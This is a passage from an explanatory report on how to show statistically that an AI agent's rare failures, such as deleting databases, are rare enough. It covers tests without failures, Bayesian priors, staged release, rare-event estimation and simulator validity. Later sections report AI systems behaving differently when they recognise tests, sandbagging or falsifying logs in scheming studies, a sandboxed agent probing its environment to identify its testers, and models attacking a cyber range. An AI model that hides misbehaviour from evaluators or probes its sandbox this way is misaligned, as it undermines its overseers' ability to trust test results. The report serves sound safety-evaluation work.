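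The record doesn't yet support a similar claim about deaths. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. Its ceiling of 0.03 per million miles, or 3 per 100 million, is almost three times the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the ceiling for fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. If one was fatal, it would be about 1.7. The human rate is also an imperfect standard because it covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and its cities get little snow.

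Matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be "nowhere near good enough". To show a tenfold reduction, a fleet would need 2.75 billion miles without a death. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March and was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would need more than 12 years to reach 2.75 billion.

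These miles also span several years, during which Waymo kept releasing new software. A claim about today's cars therefore needs an argument that the newer versions are at least as safe as the ones that did most of the driving. Nearly all the miles came after Waymo began carrying passengers. Waymo bases each release decision on a separate safety case, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works.

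### Using what people knew before the tests

The calculations so far assume that we know nothing about the system except its test results. Aircraft software, however, is approved mainly on the basis of its design, with testing in support. Bayesian statistics can combine design evidence with test results. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, called the prior, and then adjusts these probabilities according to how probable the test results would be at each rate.

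Littlewood and Strigini favoured this approach, but warned that it needs a very strong prior to produce a very strong conclusion. In one of their examples, engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but are willing to test it for only a thousand. For a failure-free test to justify those odds, the engineers essentially have to believe in them before they start testing.

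A complete prior is also hard to defend. An engineer may have good reasons to be 90% sure that the agent can't delete a database, but no idea how to divide the other 10% between failure rates of one in a thousand tasks and one in a billion. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only the part of the prior they can justify, and the method uses whichever complete prior consistent with that part gives the least favourable conclusion.

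For the invented agent, let θ be the prior confidence that a destructive action is impossible, so that r = 0. The company wants to be 95% sure that r is no more than p, its limit of one in 120 million. A clean run is stronger evidence against high failure rates than against low ones, so the remaining doubt survives best if it all lies just above p. That is the worst case. After n clean tasks, the probability that r exceeds the limit is then

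(1 − θ)e^(−np) / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−np)]

Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean tasks the company needs:

| Prior confidence that destructive actions are impossible | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 353 million |
| 80% | 187 million |
| 90% | 90 million |
| 95% | none |

If the company is already 90% sure that the failure rate is exactly zero, it needs 90 million tasks without failure, a quarter of the original 360 million. If it is 90% sure only that the rate is below one in a billion, it needs about 102 million. But 90 million tasks is still nine months of use, and shorter tests add very little, since one million tasks without failure raise the company's confidence only from 90% to 90.1%.

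At 95% the company needs no tests, because the prior already contains the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related result for conventional software. If assessors are 95% confident that it has no faults, then after n clean hours they can expect about 10n more, which is much better than even odds of another n. But they were already 95% sure that the software would never fail, and in the worst case the clean hours raise the probability of 10n more to only 96.4%. Most of the confidence comes from the examination of the design, so reviewers should check that examination most closely.

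Language model developers have few sources for such a prior. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand a trained network well enough to justify one. They recommend placing little trust in the network and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can examine. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to delete databases, the company can inspect the permission system like any other software and may reasonably be 90% sure that it works. This prior applies to the agent together with its restrictions, so it doesn't help when customers want the agent to delete old records for them.

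The company could also point to its earlier agents. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all k of its previous uses, an observer who started with no opinion about it should give it a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) of succeeding again. Nine successes would justify a prior of about 91%. But success here means that an agent met the limit of one destructive action a year, and the company would have needed hundreds of millions of clean tasks to establish this for even one of the nine. The new agent must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. The argument is weaker still for a new model with different training and more skill.

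Audits that look for a lasting harmful goal in the model could add some evidence to the prior, depending on how often they find such a goal when one exists.

### Releasing in stages

A company can also start with a small claim and extend it as evidence accumulates, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need a billion safe hours over its life, but in the first year only a few aircraft will fly, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total. With a strong prior and its tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing can support that smaller claim. If the first year passes without a failure, the added experience supports a claim about the second year, when more aircraft are flying.

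The company in the example could start with its million clean tests and release the agent to a few customers who give it 100,000 tasks in the first month. At the ceiling of 3 in a million, it should expect at most 0.3 destructive actions in that month. After each month without one, it could let the next month's tasks rise to 10% of the new total. Its customers supply at most 10 million tasks a month, so it would reach 360 million clean tasks after about six years. It could save almost three years by doubling the total each month until it reached 10 million tasks a month, but then it should expect up to three destructive actions in each month of doubling.

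Smaller steps don't make the agent safer. For Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer, the probability that a run of a million clean tasks will reach 360 million is one in 360, however the company divides up the release. A slow release does let the company stop when the failure comes, before most customers have the agent. If the company can justify a prior confidence of 90% that destructive actions are impossible, the probability of reaching 360 million clean tasks is at least 90%. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when there is a justified prior.

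Koopman also objects that early customers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but consider the arrangement ethical as long as there is evidence that the risk is tolerable at every stage. The early customers of an AI agent should at least keep backups and know that they are part of the test.

Failures during a staged release can be useful if people survive them and learn from them. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and regulators can order a repair or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying after a fault is discovered and some repairs are imperfect. Aviation rules make this easier by requiring that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a fault usually causes a less serious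 incident first. An AI company can use backups and permission checks in a similar way. It should treat a blocked attempt to delete a database as a warning and count it as a failure of the agent, even though no customer lost anything.

Staged release depends on the first failure being tolerable. If the agent deletes one customer's database, the company can pay compensation, withdraw the agent and start again with a lower claim. If a single failure could irreversibly harm people who never used the product, limiting the number of customers makes a failure in the first month less likely but doesn't reduce the damage it would do. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rule out any strategy of recovering and learning from failures for systems that are too important to fail. The company has to find its evidence for such a system before the first release.

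## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

A run of tests without failures puts an upper bound on a fault's rate, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. A passed task counts the same whether the agent would fail it once in 50 attempts or once in a billion. Researchers have tried to learn more from each test. Some measure how likely each query is to cause a failure and extrapolate from the queries most likely to do so. Others test mostly on inputs where failures are likely, then correct the estimated rate for that selection.

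### The probability that one query goes wrong

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query safely a thousand times and harmfully the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability p(x) of a query x as the probability that a reply to x shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate p(x) by sending the same query hundreds of times and counting the replies that show the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can instead calculate p(x) from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word or word fragment, which takes much less computation.

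The deployment rate of a fault is the average of its elicitation probability p(x) over the tasks that customers send, and a few tasks can account for most of that average. Suppose ten tasks in every million have an elicitation probability of 30% and the rest have a probability near zero. The rate is then about 3 per million, but a random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of containing none of the ten.

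Jones and colleagues therefore study the highest elicitation probabilities. They define a level Q(n) that only one query in n reaches. With 1,000 test queries, a developer can read off Q(100) directly and Q(1,000) roughly, but has to extrapolate to Q(1,000,000). The team uses these levels to forecast three things:

- the highest elicitation probability among n queries
- the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability
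- the chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers each of n queries once

The chance of at least one bad reply is closest to what the company in the example needs to know about destructive actions. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest of many values. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in 100 years from a shorter record. One of its theorems states that if the highest of many independent values settles into a stable pattern as their number grows, that pattern belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these families, the Gumbel distribution, fits elicitation probabilities once they have converted each into a score:

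ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher elicitation probability gives a higher score. Under a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the probability that a query scores above some high value ψ is

1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

because 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small. For the score that only one query in n exceeds, this probability is 1/n, so

ψ(n) = μ + β log n

The highest scores therefore rise in a straight line as log n grows. In terms of probabilities, this is a power law:

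−log Q(n) = e^(−μ) n^(−β)

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻². In base 10, −log Q(n) has halved from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving, the elicitation probability will be 10⁻¹, or 10%, for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 32%, for the worst in 100,000.

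Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, so the result depends heavily on which queries the test set contains. They justify the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with training. Picking the worst of n queries is a kind of optimisation, and language models' errors fall as a power law as developers optimise them more in training. The theorem about maxima supports the assumption more generally, but it applies only far enough out in the tail, and they concede that a test set may be too small to reach that region.

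Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer do not reveal the drop.

### How accurate the forecasts were

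The main experiment covered harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against larger sets of up to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence or a keyword in it. The team fitted a line to the highest ten scores and, for comparison, a bell curve to all the scores.

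The table converts the published average errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Error of the Gumbel method | Error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply | 19 | 330 |

The Gumbel method is far better than the bell curve but still imprecise. According to Anthropic's summary, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth. The figure was 72% across all the settings for the highest elicitation probability. The method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which is still too often for them to serve as upper bounds.

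A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The team collected 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where harmful replies were scarce, and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, while reusing the highest value in the test set was off by a factor of 3. This result concerns fairly common failures, because 500 replies are too few to measure a probability much below one in 500.

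Jones and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test set have made the bad answer more likely than the alternative. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for their forecasts and 0.18 for the bell curve. The team notes that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does with more freedom.

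The team also used the method to predict which of two models would write more effective attacks for the same money. Across 223 settings, the predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, they were correct 79% of the time.

The team never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a longer forecast would take millions or billions of queries. They argue that going further needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Their results give this some support, since the average error for the chance of at least one bad reply grew only from a factor of 14 at 10,000 queries to 23 at 500,000. But the larger sets reused the same 100,000 queries, so the check never included a query rarer than one in 100,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is also three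 times as far on a logarithmic scale as going from 1,000 to 100,000.

For the company in the example, going from a million tasks to 120 million would mean extrapolating by a factor of 120, well within that range. But the company would be looking for tasks about a thousand times rarer than any in the study. Even if the error stayed near a factor of 20, when the forecast was one destructive action a year, the true rate could be 20 a year or one in 20 years. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range with their forecasts and list this as future work. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability after release as an early warning and updating the forecast as data arrive, which requires less precision.

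### Testing risky tasks more often

The company can concentrate its tests on the tasks it thinks are most dangerous instead of extrapolating. Suppose its engineers suspect that the agent is dangerous when it cleans up old records with administrator access, and such tasks make up 0.01% of traffic. A million randomly chosen tasks would include only about 100 of them. The company therefore tests 10,000 of these cleanup tasks separately and sees 20 destructive actions, a failure rate of 0.2%.

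At 120 million tasks a year, customers send 12,000 tasks of this kind, so the company should expect about 24 destructive actions a year from them, with a 95% range of roughly 15 to 37. To see 20 such failures by sampling randomly from all tasks, the company would have needed about 100 million tests. Testing this kind of task separately is an example of stratified sampling, in which testers divide the tasks into groups, test each group as much as they like, and weight the results by each group's share of real use.

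The rate for the other 99.99% of tasks is harder to estimate. A million tests on them without a failure still leave an upper bound of about 360 destructive actions a year. Testing the risky group ten times as much and finding 200 failures would narrow its range to between 21 and 28 a year, but would not lower the upper bound for the other tasks.

These tests can still refute the safety claim, because even the low end of the range for the risky group, 15 failures a year, is far above the company's limit. Blocking the agent from this work would prevent about 24 expected failures a year, but the company couldn't yet promise fewer than 360 a year from everything else.

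The company also cannot lower that ceiling by guessing at other risky groups. If it moves half of the million tests to tasks that look suspicious and again finds no failures, the ceiling for the remaining tasks doubles to 720 a year. Without outside knowledge of where failures lie, tests that find no failures give the lowest ceiling when their mix of tasks matches real traffic.

### Searching for rare inputs

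Importance sampling extends the same correction from groups to individual inputs. Let f(x) be how often input x occurs in real use and g(x) how often testers use it. The failure rate in real use is then the average, over the tests, of

f(x)/g(x) × (1 if x causes a failure, 0 if not)

If testers use an input 1,000 times as often as customers do, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

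*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied this to very small language models with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was the model producing one particular word fragment as its next output. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish that the true probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would almost never have shown the event.

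Their importance sampling methods used the model's internal gradients to find inputs that made the chosen output more likely, sampled those inputs more often, and corrected the estimate for the oversampling. Both methods did better than random sampling, but they had to find at least one input that triggered the event. Otherwise their estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a fixed-length string that looks random. No feasible search can find an input with a particular hash, but it is easy to estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random.

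They therefore also tried methods that don't need a triggering input. The better of these fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling.

Both results depend on a correction that a developer could not make. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their scoring rule can't handle an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody knows the true probabilities of rare failures before release. They propose a scoring rule that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In their experiments, importance sampling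 often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the method based on internal activity tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages, so researchers can treat a one-in-a-billion event as nine one-in-ten steps. They run a batch of cases, keep the tenth that came closest to the event, make variations of those and repeat. In one- and four-layer models, this was more accurate than the older activity-based method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency might suit a safety case, but it doesn't guarantee that the true rate is below the estimate.

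*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies a similar staged method to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. For those two models, it estimates the probability of needlessly long replies, using as few as 200 runs for an estimate. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, so the paper presents the probabilities as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

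Reply length also suits this method unusually well, because a reply has to become fairly long before it becomes very long. To use the method for destructive actions, the company would need to measure how close the agent came to taking one, such as by counting the safeguards it got past. Such a measure would give no warning if the agent deleted a database with a single unexpected command.

### Making rare replies common

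*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) keeps the query fixed and looks for rare replies to it. The study starts with 313 harmful requests and five open models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B helped with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply, but with 74% at least once when 10,000 replies were randomly sampled for each request. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

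To estimate such rates without 10,000 replies per request, the team makes an unsafe copy of the model by changing its internal activity in a direction that weakens refusal. The copy gives harmful replies far more often. The team then multiplies each harmful reply by a correction:

probability of this reply from the original model / probability from the unsafe copy

This gives the right answer on average if the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can, but a single run can still be badly wrong. If the copy almost never writes the original's typical harmful reply, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the copy with the original, or by having the copy write the beginning of a reply and the original finish it.

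The team's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The team could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, where ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no cases. It also reports much lower rates, such as 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4. But the comparison sets had only 10,000 replies per request, too few to verify rates far below one in 10,000. At 5 in a trillion, ordinary sampling would need 200 billion replies to find one case on average.

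Small changes in wording greatly changed the rates. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways without making it deliberately deceptive. One rewrite raised Phi-4's rate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a factor of 300 million. For the same request, one rewrite raised the estimate for Qwen2.5 7B from zero to 14%. A very low rate for one wording is therefore almost no evidence about what customers will see.

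Angell and colleagues respond by estimating rates for many queries and using the whole distribution of those rates. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst rates in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split probably puts rewrites of the same request in both parts. They also suggest that their estimates could replace the single fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on.

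The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually does not. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to longer conversations with a simulated user, but have not tested the extension. An agent's task may have dozens of steps, and the correction ratios for each step are multiplied together. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the run's final weight in the estimate is about 117, and if it is 0.9, the weight is about 0.005. A few heavily weighted runs could then determine the whole estimate.

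### A lower bound from Transluce

In its 2025 project *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, the non-profit research lab Transluce trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in open-weight models. The lab's summary of the project appears on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page. The project's "propensity bound" is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses fit a description of the behaviour.

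A lower bound can show that a fault occurs at a non-negligible rate on certain prompts, but a safety case needs an upper bound. If the search finds nothing, the lower bound is close to zero, which is compatible with any true rate.

The figure also doesn't measure how often customers write such prompts. Suppose a search finds a kind of prompt on which the company's agent deletes data at least 10% of the time. These prompts would cause at least 12 destructive actions a year if they made up one task in a million, but none if customers never wrote them. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, makes the same point and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic user simulators.

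### What an estimate has to assume

Forecasting by extrapolation requires a smooth tail. Suppose one task in a million involves an unusual database setting that always makes the agent delete data, and the agent is otherwise almost perfectly safe. A sample of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing that setting. The ten highest scores may then lie on a neat line that predicts almost no failures, while customers experience 120 a year. Jones and colleagues suggest testing the fit of each of the three extreme-value families and modelling whether the sample has reached the tail. Those checks can detect a bend within the observed scores, but not one that begins beyond them. Without a separate argument for smoothness, the result is an estimate with a tolerance of a factor of ten or more, not a predictive bound.

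All these methods also require an estimate of what customers will send. In the stratified example, if the risky tasks make up 0.03% of traffic instead of 0.01%, they cause 72 destructive actions a year instead of 24. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past usage or a small trial release can supply such queries, but accept that attackers adapt and that users find new uses. Changing the agent's tools can also alter the elicitation probabilities. The range of 15 to 37 is therefore a predictive bound only if the traffic share and the agent stay the same.

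The grader must also be more reliable as the rate gets lower, because the methods estimate how often the grader flags a reply. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, the estimate can't fall much below that level even if the model never misbehaves. Missed failures lower the estimate. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their AI judge is fallible and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could hide harmful behaviour from it. The company has an advantage here because a program can check whether a test database still exists after each task.

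Finally, a sample can't reveal a behaviour if it doesn't contain the trigger. If the agent deletes data only after a certain date, every task tested before that date has an elicitation probability of zero, and reweighting or extrapolating zeros still gives zero. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some small probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action across it. They say this needs a very strict definition of catastrophe, so that harmless accidents don't count. Their search methods would still have to find the trigger. Their alternative, based on internal activity, would not, but they had tested it only on individual word fragments in models of up to four layers, with inputs made of independently chosen fragments.

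## When deployment differs from the test

Customers will use an AI system in conditions its developer never tried, and a trigger that no test contains is one example. The tested range is the set of inputs, tools and conditions under which someone has compared predictions with the system's actual behaviour. Within this range, the developer knows roughly how large the errors have been. To predict behaviour outside it, the developer has to extrapolate and argue that past errors are still a guide.

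The tested range is usually smaller than the set of conditions a company has simulated, because it includes only those for which the company has checked the simulation against real use. If the company in the invented example simulates tasks in coding, law and accounting but has made this check only for coding, the tested range covers only coding, however many legal tasks the company has simulated.

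If the company has checked its forecasts only for ten tools used one at a time, it has not checked them for any of the 45 possible pairs. A tool that reads private files and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both can send a customer's files to a stranger.

A forecast can fail because the real inputs or tools differ from those in the test, because a simulated environment did not respond as the real one does, or because the model recognised the test and behaved differently in it. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately.

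### Different inputs and tools

The company can measure this gap by sampling real tasks, from a trial release if necessary, and counting how many have no close counterpart among the tasks it used to check its forecasts. It can also train a classifier to tell test tasks from real ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the two sets are probably similar, though a better classifier might still find a difference.

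Even a small share of unfamiliar tasks can ruin a bound. Let u be the share of real tasks outside the tested range, and c the ceiling on a fault's rate inside it. If the company knows nothing about the unfamiliar tasks, the fault could occur in all of them, so the overall ceiling is

(1 − u)c + u

Suppose u is one in 1,000, so that 120,000 of the agent's yearly tasks are outside the tested range. The ceilings must count each of those tasks as a possible failure. The ceiling for misreported tools rises from 35 to 135 per 100,000 tasks, and the ceiling for destructive actions rises from 3 to about 1,003 in a million. Nobody expects the agent to delete something in every unfamiliar task, but the company needs something besides the test to rule that out, such as a permission system that blocks deletions whatever the task. It could also have the agent refuse unfamiliar tasks, though a filter that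 caught 99% of them would still let 1,200 a year through.

A rate estimate can also be badly wrong when deployment conditions differ from test conditions. OpenAI tested its agents on deliberately tricky tasks in simulated workplace software, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the overall rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, it cut the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A developer that tested Sol without the policy and released it with the policy would have predicted more than twice the actual rate on these tasks.

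Astra had fewer such outcomes than Sol in both conditions, but the ratio between them fell from 5.5 to 2.7. The rates of destructive actions were 2.9% for Sol and zero for Astra without the policy, and zero for both with it.

A trend can also reverse when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the old agent misreports its tools in 40 of every 100,000 tasks of any kind, while the new one does so in 20 per 100,000 coding tasks and 60 per 100,000 research tasks. The new agent then misreports less often for customers who mostly write code, but more often for those who mostly do research.

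### Simulated environments that respond wrongly

AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could break into well-defended systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

AISI listed several ways the network differed from real ones. No people or AI systems responded to the attack, one of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These differences made the task easier, but the network was also small and had none of the outdated systems that real organisations accumulate, which may have made it harder. Readers can tell from this list that the success rate might differ on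 a real network, but not by how much.

The comparison between models is more reliable, because all three were tested on the same network. But that network contained a mistake, and perhaps only the newer models could exploit it.

The tested model can also differ from the released one. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the public version has stricter safeguards.

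A developer can measure a simulated environment's error directly by running the same agent on the same tasks in both the simulated and the real environment, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 after its release. If the developer can show that the simulation understates a fault's rate by at most a factor of k, it can multiply its ceiling on that rate by k. With a k of 21, the size of OpenAI's worst error for that model, a ceiling of 3 destructive actions per million tasks becomes 63. But if the simulated databases make the fault impossible, no multiplier can correct the ceiling.

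Comparing two simulated agents cancels the errors they share, but not errors that affect only the new agent. Such an error could arise if the new agent is the first to use a command that the simulation handles badly.

### When a simulator's verdict counts as evidence

Some simulators are themselves AI models. A world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment will change after an action. Researchers use world models to test robots and driving software. The system being tested chooses an action, and the world model predicts what happens next, usually as video. After many such steps, the simulation produces a result such as "no collision".

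Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that nobody should accept a world model's verdict as safety evidence until the model has passed tests of its own. Engineers design a conventional simulator's physics and can check it against measurements, whereas a world model learns its physics from recordings and generates futures for which no recording exists.

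The recordings also mostly show what human drivers chose to do. If the driving software does something that people rarely do, the world model has little basis for predicting the result. These rare actions may be the most important ones for a safety test to cover.

Oefinger and colleagues adapt two requirements from established safety engineering. The first is that the simulator be faithful enough for a declared use. For testing driving software, this means the simulated world has to react correctly to whatever the software does. Realistic video is weak evidence that it will. One driving world model in the study produced better video than another but was worse at following the actions it received.

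They also require developers to declare the simulator's operating limits. Engineers can specify these limits for a conventional simulator, but a world model's limits depend on its training data, so its developers have to find them statistically. The simulator must then detect and refuse inputs beyond those limits, and its developers must state how many steps ahead its predictions stay accurate.

The proposal arranges these requirements in five levels. Using a language model to imitate an AI agent's tools raises similar problems, so the last column of this table gives an invented equivalent for a simulated file system.

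| Level | What the simulator has to show | Equivalent for a simulated file system |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Its output looks realistic | File lists and error messages look real |
| L1 | Different actions have correspondingly different results | Renaming a file and deleting it have different effects |
| L2 | Its reactions are valid within declared limits, and it refuses inputs outside them | It handles a stated list of commands correctly for 30 steps, and stops the test if the agent uses any other |
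| L3 | People can tell its failures from those of the system under test | Reviewers can tell whether the agent deleted a file or the simulator forgot it |
| L4 | Within the limits, results in simulation correlate with real results | Agents that misbehave more in simulation also misbehave more in real use |

A verdict does not count as evidence at L0 or L1. It becomes valid at L2, within the declared limits, and counts as safety evidence at L4.

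However, even L4 mainly supports trend claims. If a simulator's failure rate is half the true rate for every system, its results correlate perfectly with the true rates. To estimate the true rate from its output, a developer has to know that the error is a factor of two. To bound the rate of a particular fault, the developer needs a limit on the simulator's error for that fault, and a correlation based on common faults doesn't give one for rare faults.

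The levels are also largely untried. Oefinger and colleagues have applied only L0, L1 and part of L2, and only to the two driving models. They acknowledge that there is no general method yet for detecting inputs outside a world model's training range, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce.

### Whether models can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in what a model writes and in its internal activity. Needham and colleagues (2025) proposed classifying models' written reasoning by what made the models suspect a test, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses their classification. One category is memorisation, where the model recognises a published benchmark from memory.

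*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe for each of six open-weight models, from four families, to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one random prompt of each kind, every probe ranked the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* makes the same point about probes in general. A probe may also detect something other than a test. That study compares benchmark maths problems with ordinary WildChat conversations, which a classifier could tell apart by the arithmetic alone.

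Agents can look for clues as well as receive them. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Models also say more often than they used to that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's system card reports that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra said it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

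Training can increase this kind of reasoning without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026 by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, followed the company's o3 model through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. Although this stage included no alignment tests, the share of such tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply started to call every test an alignment test.

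### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To show that recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about being tested, or the clues it receives, while keeping the task the same.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, o3 occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment", and such reasoning affected how often it misbehaved.

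In one of their tests, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to underperform. In a variant, scoring below the threshold would block its release. The model's reasoning about being in a test increased during training only in the first version, so it seemed to think about the test more when it had something to gain from manipulating the result.

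They also compared a late checkpoint from this training with the released o3. In the test that gave the model a reason to underperform, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which pressured the model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the later training had given the model better reasons for behaving well or taught it to leave its reasoning unstated.

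Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse in it than in deployment. OpenAI's Astra card points out that a model may be careless because it thinks it is in a toy environment. Developers therefore can't assume that test results err in a particular direction.

For a safety case, the worrying possibility is that the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests and never misbehaves in those, the rate among the rest is

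observed rate / (1 − a)

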